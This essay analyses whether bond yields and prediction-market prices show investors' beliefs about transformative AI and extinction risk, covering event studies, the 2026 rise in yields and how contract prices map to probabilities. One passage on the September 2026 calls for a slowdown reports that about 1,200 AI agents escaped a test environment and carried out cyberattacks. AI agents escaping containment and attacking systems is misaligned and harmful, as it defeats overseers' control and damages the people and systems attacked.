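Andrews and Farboodi apply a version of the Ramsey rule to forward yields to infer investors' beliefs from the falls in yields. A forward yield is the yearly return that investors can lock in today on a loan that starts in the future. They use TIPS to calculate this yield for loans that start in ten years and end no more than twenty years from now, because they assume AI's effects on long-run growth will have begun by then. They then compare the average change around releases with the average change around all dates.

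Growing uncertainty about AI would lower distant forward yields more than near ones, because uncertainty about a yearly growth rate compounds over time. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no extra fall in distant yields. The whole forward curve moved down by about 0.098 percentage points, a larger fall than in nearly 99% of the placebo runs.

Under the Ramsey rule, this fall in yields can reflect lower expected growth or a smaller perceived chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If γ, the curvature of utility, is 2 and only growth expectations changed, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If growth expectations didn't change, it lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Both could also have changed, because the rule fixes only their combined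 effect. For example, investors could have raised their growth forecast by 0.05 points and lowered their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome by 0.198 points.

Over 30 releases, these small changes would add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth, which is most of the growth that rich countries normally expect. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. It can't fall that far unless it starts at least that high, and 2.93% a year amounts to a 59% chance over thirty years. Yet the thirty-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, and under the Ramsey rule it can't be lower than the yearly chance of an extreme outcome unless something else pulls it down. Either other news raised investors' estimates again between releases, or the translation gets the size badly wrong. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large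 and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

### Comparing ordinary Treasuries with TIPS

Because extinction and abundance affect all payments due on the same day equally, the price-ratio test can show whether a changed chance of either explains the falls on its own. If investors' estimate of the chance of extinction within twenty years dropped from 10% to 9%, twenty-year Treasuries and twenty-year TIPS would both become about 1.1% more expensive, and the ratio between their prices would stay the same. Andrews and Farboodi calculated this ratio for maturities from two to twenty years:

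price of Treasury / price of TIPS = ((1 + Treasury yield) / (1 + TIPS yield))^(−h)

Here h is the number of years until both bonds pay.

The price of ordinary Treasuries relative to TIPS hardly changed for short maturities. It rose for maturities of nine years or more, and the rise was marginally significant at first and more significant at longer maturities. Andrews and Farboodi "strongly reject" the idea that only the chance of extinction or abundance changed. Investors also seem to have lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation.

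The test doesn't rule out that a lower chance of extinction or abundance could account for the whole fall in real yields, which is the part that matters for AI risk claims. Suppose the chance of extinction within twenty years fell from 10% to 9%, and investors also came to expect inflation to be 0.02 percentage points lower each year. The price of TIPS would rise by 1.1%, entirely because of the lower extinction risk. The price of ordinary Treasuries would rise by about 1.5%, so the ratio would change even though extinction risk explained the whole fall in real yields.

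### How the authors' reading changed

In *Pricing Transformative AI* (July 2025), Andrews and Farboodi examined 15 AI model releases from 2023 and 2024, including some by DeepSeek. They found that bond yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. They concluded that the releases had led investors to expect less growth, to see extinction or abundance as less likely, or both.

They had expected something else. If releases brought important news, yields should have moved more than usual around them, sometimes up and sometimes down. In fact the movements were no larger than around random dates, but they went down more consistently. Andrews told MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that he found the fall in yields "very, very surprising". (The article also says that bond prices fell, when in fact they rose.)

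The paper has gone through several versions, and the size of the estimated change in beliefs has varied a good deal:

| Version | Releases | Fall in yields | Fall in yearly chance of an extreme outcome, if that explains everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15, in 2023–24 | Average above 12 basis points | 0.132 points |
| September 2025 | 15, in 2023–24 | Median above 10 basis points for most maturities | 0.208 points |
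| July 2026 | 30, from November 2022 to December 2025 | Average above 10 basis points at some maturities | 0.098 points |

An estimate that rises by half in two months and then halves is at most a guide to the order of magnitude.

The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper had a new title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Cowen quoted the paper's abstract on Marginal Revolution and answered the question "No". Andrews and Farboodi (2025) came close to the same answer in their summary for a general audience, *What Does the Market Really Think About AI*, where they wrote that bond investors seemed unconvinced that AI would bring lasting, widespread growth or anything more extreme.

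But "No" was too strong even then. An event study measures how beliefs change, and investors can lower their estimate of something and still think it fairly likely. Andrews and Farboodi wrote in the same September paper that investors took the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI models moved the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI.

By July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi had made this their main conclusion. The abstract no longer mentions lower growth or a smaller chance of extinction. The paper still includes that reading, but only as the result of one simple model. It also offers explanations in which AI makes bond buyers poorer, gives wealthy savers more to invest or improves the government's finances. In some of these, yields fall because investors expect AI to bring more growth. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation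 is right.

The July 2026 results are therefore poor evidence that investors have dismissed AI risk. They do count against the simple view that each impressive model makes investors more afraid of extinction and changes nothing else, because yields should then have risen around the "faster" releases.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these samples are closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can download, modify and run it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the event study with 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones, including models from Meta, DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba.

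Thirty-year Treasury yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower after the release of a closed model and 11 to 15 basis points higher after the release of an open one. TIPS yields moved in the same directions but by less, falling 7 to 10 basis points after closed releases and rising 7 to 9 after open ones. When Björkegren combined the two kinds of release, the effect was close to zero.

The difference between open and closed releases is better supported than the rise after open releases. The difference held when he dropped pairs of releases, changed the length of the window or controlled for other news, although it was not statistically significant in some of the smaller samples. In several of these checks, the rise after open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

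Including the open models helps with the problem of the estimated effect's size. Björkegren calculated that the 2025 results implied releases in 2023 and 2024 had left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, when the average yield was about 4.25%. If open releases raise yields, the total effect of all releases could be close to zero. The falls in expected growth or extinction risk inferred from the yield changes would then mostly cancel out too.

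The new pattern is hard to explain as a reaction to AI progress, because open and closed models use similar technology and Metaculus forecasters changed their predictions by similar amounts after both. Björkegren found no consistent difference in yields between releases that brought the forecast forward and releases that pushed it back, whereas for Andrews and Farboodi this was the most important distinction. The two findings may be compatible, since his sample is about half open models and ends in August 2025. His estimates for closed models alone point the same way as theirs but are very imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, they still found that yields fell around "faster" releases, though with less statistical significance.

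Björkegren found that neither a model's performance nor its distance from the best model of the day explained the difference. Among open models, Chinese origin didn't explain it either. He suggests that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and that those companies may borrow to do so, which would raise yields. Investors may also expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely or to be more dangerous, and under the Ramsey rule either belief would raise yields. Open and closed releases may also have happened to coincide with different kinds of unrelated news.

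## The rise in long-term yields in 2026 and how much of it AI explains

Chow and colleagues argued in January 2023 that long-term real rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI or extinction. Those rates have risen a great deal since then, and the thirty-year US real rate has more than doubled.

| Yield on TIPS | January 2023 | October 2023 | December 2024 | May 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
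|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year | 1.29% | 2.41% | 2.09% | 2.04% | 2.78% |
| Thirty-year | 1.42% | 2.48% | 2.31% | 2.73% | 3.19% |

The first four columns are Federal Reserve monthly averages, which the St. Louis Fed publishes in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, and in the ALFRED archive. The last column gives single-day figures from Trading Economics, which the German financial site Aktiencheck reported in *US-Anleihen* (2026). Its ten-year figure matches the October average in FRED.

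The thirty-year yield has risen by 1.77 percentage points. Chow and colleagues calculated that Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of transformative AI should add about three points. If AI explained the whole rise, investors would have moved a little over halfway towards her view.

The timing fits that explanation poorly. Three quarters of the rise in the ten-year yield had already happened by October 2023. The yield was slightly lower in May 2026 than in December 2024, although AI models had improved greatly in between. It then rose by 0.74 percentage points in five months. A war, an oil shock and a change of direction at the Federal Reserve (the Fed) also happened in 2026, so it is hard to tell whether bond traders were belatedly reacting to AI that summer.

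Ordinary Treasury yields, which include compensation for inflation, rose too. GlobalCapital reported that the ten-year yield hit 5% on 14 September for the first time since 2023. Two days later the ten-year TIPS yield touched 2.69%, its highest since November 2008, according to *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026), a report that the Chinese financial site 金融界 labels as AI-generated. On 3 December the ten-year Treasury yield was still 5.06% and the thirty-year yield was 5.40%, according to More's *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%* (2026).

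The gap between the ordinary yield and the TIPS yield, called the breakeven rate, is the average inflation at which the two bonds would pay the same. Two auctions of ten-year TIPS a year apart show how little it has changed:

| Auction of ten-year TIPS | Ordinary ten-year yield | TIPS yield | Breakeven rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.00% | 1.84% | 2.16% |
| November 2026 | 5.05% | 2.90% | 2.15% |

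The whole one-point rise in the ordinary yield was a rise in the real yield, the rate that the Ramsey rule describes, so 2026 is a better test of the theory than a year in which investors only came to expect more inflation. The 2025 figures are from Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025).

The split may be somewhat imprecise. Consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, according to Aktiencheck's *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). David Enna, who writes Tipswatch, called a 2.15% breakeven rate highly unlikely as an inflation forecast and thought it reflected a turbulent week in the markets. If investors were selling TIPS in a hurry, the TIPS yield overstated the real rate.

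### The causes that economists and reporters name

Hindustan Times' *Governments are making a dangerous bet on the AI boom* attributes the rise in long-term yields to stubborn inflation, large government deficits, the Iran war, tariffs and the scale of data-centre investment. It adds that Kevin Warsh, the new chair of the Fed, made a poor first impression on investors. Wolfers (2026), in *Three Borrowers Walk Into The Bond Market*, names three sources of demand for loans: AI companies, the US government and an uncertain future in which countries may have to borrow for much bigger armies.

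Expensive oil and higher inflation don't raise real yields directly, because TIPS already compensate holders for inflation, but they can do so by leading the central bank to raise interest rates. In September 2026 the Fed raised its rate for the first time since 2023, and by November investors expected about four more rises by the following September. Another Aktiencheck report, *US-Anleihen* (2026), reports that the ten-year TIPS yield climbed from 2.66% to 2.91% between 9 and 13 November while the breakeven rate stayed close to 2.2%. It concludes that investors were preparing for tighter Fed policy.

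Central-bank policy explains the rise in short-term yields better than the rise in long-term ones. If four quarter-point rises keep the Fed's rate one point higher for three years, they add about 0.3 points to the average rate over ten years but only 0.1 points over thirty. Policy can explain much of the rise in thirty-year yields only if investors expect high rates to last or demand extra yield for the risk of being wrong.

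Deficits are a longer-lasting cause of high yields. The US government is borrowing about 6% of GDP a year, which Wolfers says is the most since the Second World War outside a war or a recession. He thinks the new element is that investors no longer expect Washington to do anything about it. Higher yields also widen the deficit, because each extra percentage point adds interest costs of 1.3% of GDP a year within a decade, and the government has to borrow to pay them.

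Wolfers also argues that US bonds are losing the yield discount they had as the safest place to keep money. He points to the president's pressure on the Fed and to threats against the agencies that produce official statistics. Such a loss of trust would raise the real yield on Treasuries even if nobody's view of growth, inflation or AI changed.

Yields on thirty-year bonds in America, France, Japan and Britain are all near their highest since the financial crisis of 2007–09. Extinction would end payments on all of these bonds, so fear of extinction should raise real yields by roughly the same amount everywhere. In September, though, yields on twenty- and thirty-year British bonds reached their highest since 1998, while the American thirty-year yield was only at its highest since 2004. These yields are not adjusted for inflation, so differences in expected inflation could explain part of the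 gap, but at least some of the British rise must have a cause specific to Britain.

### Borrowing for data centres

AI appears on these lists mostly as a source of borrowing. The bank Goldman Sachs expects $1 trillion of data-centre investment in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Wolfers cites the bank's estimate that AI has accounted for $500 billion of new debt this year. If US output is about $32 trillion, that debt is roughly a quarter of the federal deficit.

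Other companies are competing for the same lenders. Aktiencheck's *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026) cites an estimate by the rating agency Fitch that financially sound American companies outside finance sold about $940 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026. That was over $230 billion, or 33%, more than a year earlier.

When companies want to borrow more at the current interest rate than savers want to lend, the rate rises until some people save more or other borrowers drop out. This can happen without anyone involved holding a strong view about AI. A company that borrows at 6% to build a data centre needs only to expect it to earn more than 6%, and the pension fund that lends the money needs only to expect repayment. A family that may never think about AI puts off buying a house because mortgages have become expensive.

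Heavy borrowing for data centres makes a high real rate harder to interpret, because it raises rates even if everyone saves as before and nobody expects extinction or 30% growth. According to Hindustan Times, yields have risen before growth has sped up, and AI has not yet measurably raised productivity, even in China, where its use may be most widespread.

### How much extinction risk the rise allows

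Neither Wolfers nor Hindustan Times estimates how many basis points each cause contributed. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the answer depends on them. They apply to the thirty-year real yield, which rose by 1.77 percentage points between January 2023 and 23 November 2026.

| Cause of the rise | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Central-bank policy | 0.10 points | 0.55 points |
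| Government borrowing | 0.15 points | 0.50 points |
| War and weaker trust in US institutions | 0.05 points | 0.35 points |
| Borrowing for data centres | 0.05 points | 0.30 points |
| All four together | 0.35 points | 1.70 points |
| Left over from 1.77 points | 1.42 points | 0.07 points |
| Extra chance of extinction within thirty years, if it explains everything left over | 34% | 2% |

The low estimate for central-bank policy is the effect of four quarter-point rate rises lasting three years. The high estimate is how much the thirty-year real yield fell between October 2023 and September 2024, as the Fed moved towards cutting rates. The other figures have less support, though none is far-fetched.

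By the Ramsey rule, each percentage point of the rise in yields that other causes don't explain can represent one percentage point of extra extinction risk a year. With the low estimate of those other causes, the yearly risk could have risen by about 1.4 percentage points, and with the high estimate, by 0.07. Halfway between the two estimates, the extra chance of extinction within thirty years is 20%. The same yield is therefore consistent with investors having ignored AI risk and with their having come to share Scott Alexander's fears.

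The starting date matters almost as much. The thirty-year yield rose by only 0.71 points when measured from October 2023 instead of January. With the same low estimate for the other causes, the maximum increase in the chance of extinction drops from 34% to about 10%.

If fear of losing out to AI has also lowered the thirty-year rate by one point, the range rises from 2–34% to 27–51%. Higher growth expectations would have the opposite effect. If γ is 1, a rise in investors' expected growth from 2% to 3.4% a year would explain all 1.42 points without any extra extinction risk.

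Comparing the two maturities gives a little evidence about the cause. If both TIPS are treated as bonds that make a single payment, the implied real return for the years after the first ten rose 1.9 points, from about 1.5% to about 3.4%, while the return over the first ten years rose 1.5 points. Investors who feared mainly that AI would kill everyone by the mid-2030s should have demanded the larger increase for the first ten years. The larger increase for later years fits a cause that investors expect to last, such as government borrowing or the extra return lenders want for tying up their money for decades.

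### The week after the calls for a slowdown

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call. Amodei's reasons included AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July incident in which about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and carried out cyberattacks. A GlobalCapital editorial on the call also cited a researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. If investors had previously seen no such risk and then adopted that estimate, the ten-year real yield would have risen by about one percentage point.

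Yields rose on the Monday, when the ten-year Treasury hit 5%, but they had been climbing before Amodei published anything. *Bond Bloodbath* (Richter, 2026) reports that the thirty-year yield had reached 5.37% on 10 September, and that the ten-year yield repeatedly rose to about 5% and fell back for two weeks before breaking through on 23 September. British yields had reached their highs in the week before the call.

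Other news followed that week. On Tuesday, oil prices rose and the Treasury had to offer a record 5.42% yield to sell twenty-year bonds. On Wednesday, the Fed raised its rate. On Thursday, the ten-year yield fell about six basis points to 4.95%. By then, President Trump had also dismissed the idea of a slowdown.

The call itself could have moved yields in either direction. Investors who took it as a warning would think extinction more likely, which would raise yields. Investors who believed the companies would slow down would expect less danger and less growth, which would lower yields. Little change in yields that day could mean that investors didn't care or that the two reactions cancelled out.

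Ordinary economic news can move yields as much as a large change in investors' views on AI would. On 23 September the ten-year yield jumped 13 basis points in a morning, after a business survey showed American output growing at its fastest rate for more than five years. If investors had raised their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years from zero to 1%, the yield would have risen by only ten basis points. Even the link to the survey is a guess, and Richter calls every such explanation "a form of speculation". Two-year yields rose as much as ten-year yields that morning, which suggests that investors were thinking about the Fed's next decisions. Andrews and Farboodi used 30 release dates and found only a suggestive pattern in bond yields.

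Share prices are also hard to interpret, because higher interest rates lower them. GlobalCapital wrote that the speed of the rise in rates had "rocked valuations across asset classes". Halperin told Mercatus Center that shareholders wait 10 to 20 years, on average, for the money their shares will bring in. With a wait that long, a rise of 0.13 points in long-term rates lowers share prices by roughly 1.3% to 2.6% if nothing else changes. Shares can therefore fall in a week of frightening AI news only because oil or government borrowing has pushed up interest rates.

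In February 2026 Citrini published an essay, written as if from June 2028, in which companies replace office workers with AI, wages collapse and nobody is left to buy what the companies produce. The stock market fell after the essay went viral, though David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin for Mercatus Center, said only that the market "allegedly" responded to it. Halperin doubted the story, because somebody has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces, but he saw the fall in shares as a sign of how far ahead investors look. The average thirty-year real yield slipped from 2.59% in January to 2.52% in February. We would expect a fall if people who feared for their wages were saving more, but 0.07 percentage points is an ordinary monthly change.

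### What the spending says about growth

Companies spending $1 trillion a year on data centres presumably expect a good return, so their spending is also evidence of what people believe about AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer high growth expectations from it, whereas Chow and colleagues saw little sign of such expectations in bond prices.

If a data centre lasts five years and its owners want to earn 10% a year, they need at least roughly $264 billion a year after running costs for each $1 trillion they spend. If they spend $1 trillion every year, within five years they will need about $1.3 trillion a year, or roughly 1% of world output. That is a very large sum for a young industry, but it is compatible with growth far below 30%. Some of it need not come from growth, because AI companies can also earn money by doing work that other firms now pay people to do.

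The builders may expect far more than the minimum. But they might also build because they fear falling behind a rival, even if they suspect the industry as a whole is building too much. Their spending would then overstate the growth they expect. Bond prices could understate investors' expectations for the reasons Maresca and others give, such as workers saving more because they fear for their jobs.

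The people building AI are also largely different from the people buying bonds. Halperin noted in March 2026 that people in San Francisco were betting tens of billions of dollars and their own careers on the belief that something like another industrial revolution was close, while financial markets did not seem to predict it "with any strong degree of confidence". Beckworth suggested that one side would eventually have to go bankrupt or be proved right. Halperin disagreed, because AI companies could make a great deal of money in a boom like that of the late 1990s without growth ever approaching 30%. He thought growth could accelerate much more in the longer run, perhaps in twenty years, if AI came close to automating all human work.

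At the time of the interview, the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%, which Halperin called the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. Real rates had risen by three to four percentage points since the worst of the pandemic, and he attributed this mostly to central banks' efforts to reduce inflation.

The thirty-year real rate rose another 0.44 points between his interview and 23 November. That weakens his case a little, but long-term real yields have been higher before. In January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom, when hardly any bond buyers were worried about AI, ten-year TIPS yielded 4.41%, about 1.6 points more than in November 2026.

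## When a prediction-market price is a probability

Bond yields are a poor check on AI risk claims partly because so many things move them. A prediction-market contract is about a single event, so growth, government borrowing and central banks mostly don't affect its price. But a price of 10 cents doesn't necessarily mean that traders see a 10% chance, and the two can differ most for events that are unlikely and several years away.

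### What traders believe when the price is 10 cents

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AI causes a nationwide blackout sells for 10 cents. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, shows that traders' average estimate of the chance need not be 10%. He assumes that traders ignore risk, that no single trader can move the price, and that people who think the event likely have no more money than people who think it unlikely. A trader who ignores risk stakes her whole budget on the side that looks cheap to her, even if she barely disagrees with the price.

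Suppose 100 such traders have $9 each. At a price of 10 cents, $9 buys 90 Yes contracts, or ten No contracts at 90 cents. The exchange creates one Yes and one No for every dollar it takes in, so traders must buy equal numbers of each. That happens when ten traders buy Yes and ninety buy No, for 900 contracts of each kind. A price of 10 cents therefore means that one trader in ten thinks the chance is above 10%.

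The average belief can still be almost anything from 1% to 19%. At the low end, the ten Yes buyers put the chance barely above 10% and the other ninety put it at zero, for an average of 1%. At the high end, the ten are certain that the blackout will happen and the ninety put the chance just below 10%, for an average of 19%. For any price p, the average belief lies between:

p² and 2p − p²

At 50 cents the range runs from 25% to 75%, so Manski concludes that prices near zero or $1 are much more informative about the average than prices in the middle. That is true in percentage points, but at 10 cents the average could still be anywhere from 1% to 19%. An average of 1% would be far below Scott Alexander's estimate, while 19% is almost the bottom of his range. Traders learning from the price doesn't help either. If each trader moves her estimate part of the way towards the price, everyone stays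 on the same side of it and the price doesn't change.

Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) that nobody had claimed the price was the average belief. He said the claim was that the price predicts events well, and that Manski had not shown that any other way of combining people's information predicts better. That is a fair defence where past prices can be checked against outcomes, as they can for elections and football. No AI catastrophe has ever settled a contract, so anyone who uses the price of a contract on one is relying on the beliefs behind it, and Manski's objection that the price may not be the average belief still applies.

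### When the price equals the average belief

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answer Manski by making the traders more cautious. In their main case traders have logarithmic utility, which is the Ramsey rule's γ = 1. A trader of this kind stakes little when she disagrees only slightly. The number of Yes contracts she buys is:

wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price))

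If the result is negative, she buys No instead. At a price of 10 cents, a trader with $900 who believes 15% buys 500 Yes contracts for $50, and another with $900 who believes 5% buys 500 No contracts for $450. Their orders match, and the price is the average of their beliefs. The same holds for any number of traders with equal wealth, because each one's demand is proportional to the difference between her belief and the price, and those differences sum to zero only when the price equals the average belief.

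The result also requires that traders' wealth is unrelated to their beliefs. Otherwise the price is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz think may predict better than a simple average if accurate traders have grown rich. The price also equals the simple average if beliefs are spread symmetrically around it and traders respond as strongly to an overpriced contract as to an equally underpriced one. Those conditions are most plausible for contracts priced near 50 cents.

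With other attitudes to risk, the price and the average belief differ, but usually not by much. Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated markets in which beliefs covered a range of ten percentage points, and the price was typically within one point of the average belief. They call Manski's assumptions a worst case. They also tested their account with data from the eve of the 2004 US election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and polls found that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. The average belief that fits both figures is between 54% and 59%, depending on the assumed attitude to risk and spread of beliefs.

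That is reassuring about a close election. But Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices near zero or $1 may be less reliable, especially when beliefs are widely spread, and both conditions apply to AI catastrophe. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, also finds that the price depends on traders' attitudes to risk and the spread of their beliefs. Bold traders push the price of an unlikely event above the average belief, and very cautious traders push it below.

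Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets. An AI disaster would violate that assumption. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance is 2%, that the disaster would halve everyone's consumption, and that γ is 1. A dollar is then worth twice as much if the disaster happens, so traders value the Yes contract at 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 and the No contract at 0.98. Scaling these values so that the two prices add up to $1 gives a Yes price of 3.9 cents. Part of that price is for insurance, so reading it as a probability would nearly double the estimated risk.

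Traders also bet on the contract's written rules, which may differ from the event the reader has in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts how Polymarket's customers staked over $100 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit. He wore a jacket that some news outlets called a suit and others did not, and the contract settled as No. A contract on whether AI will cause a nationwide blackout would leave more room for dispute, since investigators might take years to agree on the cause. If the chance of such a blackout is 2%, but investigators would name AI in only half of the cases where it was responsible, a contract that pays $1 is worth 1 cent.

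### The cost of waiting

Time creates a larger distortion. Suppose every trader knows that an AI disaster most people would survive has a 2% chance of happening within four years. The exchange pays no interest on stakes, while safe government bonds pay 5% a year, roughly the ten-year Treasury yield in early December 2026. A dollar in bonds grows to about $1.22 over four years.

A Yes contract will pay 2 cents on average. Since 1.6 cents in bonds also grows to 2 cents in four years, a buyer should offer at most 1.6 cents for Yes. A No contract will pay 98 cents on average, and 80.6 cents in bonds grows to the same amount, so nobody should pay more than 80.6 cents for No. A No contract costs less than that only when Yes costs more than 19.4 cents.

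Traders who believe the true probability, 2%, have no reason to trade when the price is between 1.6 and 19.4 cents, so any price in that range is stable. At 10 cents, the contract costs five times what the risk justifies. A trader could buy No at 90 cents and expect 98 cents in four years, a return of only 2.2% a year. Even a trader certain that the disaster won't happen would earn only 2.7% a year.

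A few worried people can then set the price. Someone who puts the chance at 13% should be willing to bid 10.7 cents, and traders with lower estimates don't gain by selling to her and waiting for the contract to resolve. The price range extends much further above 2 cents than below it, so the price usually errs by overstating the risk its traders see. Extinction is a separate case, because a Yes contract on it can't pay anyone.

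For likely events, the same cost can hold the price well below the probability. If traders are 98% sure that AI will reach some milestone within four years, the contract can trade anywhere from 80.6 to 98.4 cents. A reader comparing prices could conclude that traders doubt AI's progress and fear AI disasters, even though they are nearly certain of the progress and hardly worried about disasters.

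The range is less rigid in practice, because traders can sell early. If Yes falls from 10 cents to 5 within six months, someone who bought No at 90 cents can sell it for 95, a gain of 5.6% in half a year. But she is then betting on when other traders will change their minds, and short sellers in the bond market face the same problem.

### Exchanges that pay interest

Interest on stakes reduces the cost of waiting for a market to resolve. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, began paying 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions on 10 October 2024, according to its announcement, *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. In early December 2026 it was paying 3.50% to eligible US customers with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket offered 4% in March 2026, but only on 13 listed political and geopolitical events, none of which concerned AI. They included the 2028 presidential election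 and a ceasefire in Ukraine.

The table shows the same calculation for the 2% event, assuming the contract's price stays constant for four years and traders invest their interest in 5% bonds as they receive it.

| Interest on the stake | Most a buyer of Yes should offer | Yes price above which No is worth buying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 cents | 19.4 cents |
| 3.5%, as on Kalshi | 1.9 cents | 8.0 cents |
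| 4%, as on Polymarket's listed events | 1.9 cents | 6.0 cents |
| 5%, the same as bonds | 2.0 cents | 2.0 cents |

Kalshi's interest payments shrink the range by more than half, but a 2% risk can still trade at 8 cents. Under Polymarket's March terms, an AI contract belongs in the top row. The range is also wider for traders who expect higher returns elsewhere. A trader who expects 10% a year from shares, and ignores the risk of holding them, has no reason to buy a No contract that pays no interest until Yes costs 33 cents.

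Both exchanges calculate interest on the current value of a position. If a scare pushes Yes from 8 cents to 30, the holder of No receives interest on 70 cents instead of 92, so the interest gives her less reason to hold on after the price has moved against her.

### Long shots and distant dates in the data

Economists test whether prices are well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 20 cents happen 20% of the time, those at 80 cents happen 80% of the time, and so on. One form of miscalibration is the favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. Researchers first noticed it in betting on horse races.

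Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, supplied the reasoning behind the cost-of-waiting calculation and looked for the bias on Intrade, an early online exchange. They used 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets that ran for about a month or longer. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The bias was much stronger in political markets, where events at those prices happened 10.9% and 92.8% of the time. A political contract at 20 cents therefore overstated the probability by nearly half of its price.

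Page and Clemen found that prices were reasonably well calibrated near a market's close but less so more than 100 days before it. This pattern held after they controlled for event type and trading volume. They doubt that prediction markets can forecast events a year or more away, because they expect such markets to attract no trading or produce biased prices.

Waiting for the payout does not explain the whole pattern, because it should distort the most extreme prices most, and the bias on Intrade shrank as prices approached zero or $1. By Page and Clemen's reasoning, people who only want to make money should not trade at those prices when a contract has long to run, but some did. They may have enjoyed gambling, or wanted to move the price to influence others. The longest market in the sample lasted 649 days, so applying the results to a four-year contract is extrapolation.

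Election markets have a better long-range record. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, with 964 national polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. But the Iowa contracts paid according to each party's share of the vote, which is always near 50%. Near 50%, the cost of waiting for the payout pushes the price up and down about equally, so the Iowa record is weak evidence about events with a 2% chance.

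Kalshi and Polymarket have far more trading than Intrade had, but they too offer little evidence on distant events. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca pointed out in February 2026 that no market lasting much over a year and a half had both opened and closed since the exchanges started paying interest. Distant events also tend to be harder to predict, and researchers can easily mistake that difficulty for an effect of waiting. A good overall record does not show that prices on distant events are accurate, because most bets concern something else. According to Astral Codex Ten, sport makes up 81% of monthly volume on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket.

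### Real money, play money and no money

Some exchanges use play money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cite research finding that real-money and play-money markets predicted American football results about equally well. Their own evidence comes from Probability Football, a free contest in which players estimated each team's chance of winning. In 2003 they added two imaginary players, one using prices from the real-money exchange Tradesports and the other using prices from a play-money exchange. The two finished seventh and ninth among almost 2,000 entrants.

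Football games finish within days, so the result is weak evidence about markets that would tie up money for years. Waiting is a disadvantage with play money too, since a player who locks up her tokens until 2030 can't use them to climb the rankings in the meantime. Some markets also attract very few traders. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* studies Manifold, a play-money site, and excludes about a third of its settled yes-or-no markets because they lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders.

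A forecasting platform such as Metaculus avoids the problem, because forecasters stake nothing. Someone who believes 2% can simply enter 2%, whatever bonds pay. The weakness is that she has little to gain by getting small numbers right. Probability Football scored each forecast as:

100 − 400 × (outcome − forecast)²

The scoring rule counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Players earn the most points on average by entering the probability they believe, but a player who believes 2% and enters 5% scores only 0.36 points lower on average. A trader who puts the chance at 2% and sells Yes at 5 cents expects to gain 3 cents per contract, before the cost of waiting. For a claim about a rare disaster, a platform's median forecast isn't distorted by the cost of waiting, but its forecasters have less reason than traders to work out whether the chance is 2% or 5%.

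Prizes can make this worse. Probability Football paid only its top three players, and about 40% of players entered 0% or 100% for at least a tenth of the games. Those players made up only 5% of the top twentieth, because over a season of more than 250 games, exaggerated forecasts hurt a player's score. But in a contest with only a few questions about rare disasters, a player who answers 0% every time is the most likely to win.

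### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is to pay traders interest that matches what they could earn elsewhere. Intrade paid a bank rate on balances above $20,000, but its long-dated prices were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that too few traders received the interest, or that good traders could earn more by using the same money for several trades in a row. Five successive trades a year that each return 2% earn more than 10%.

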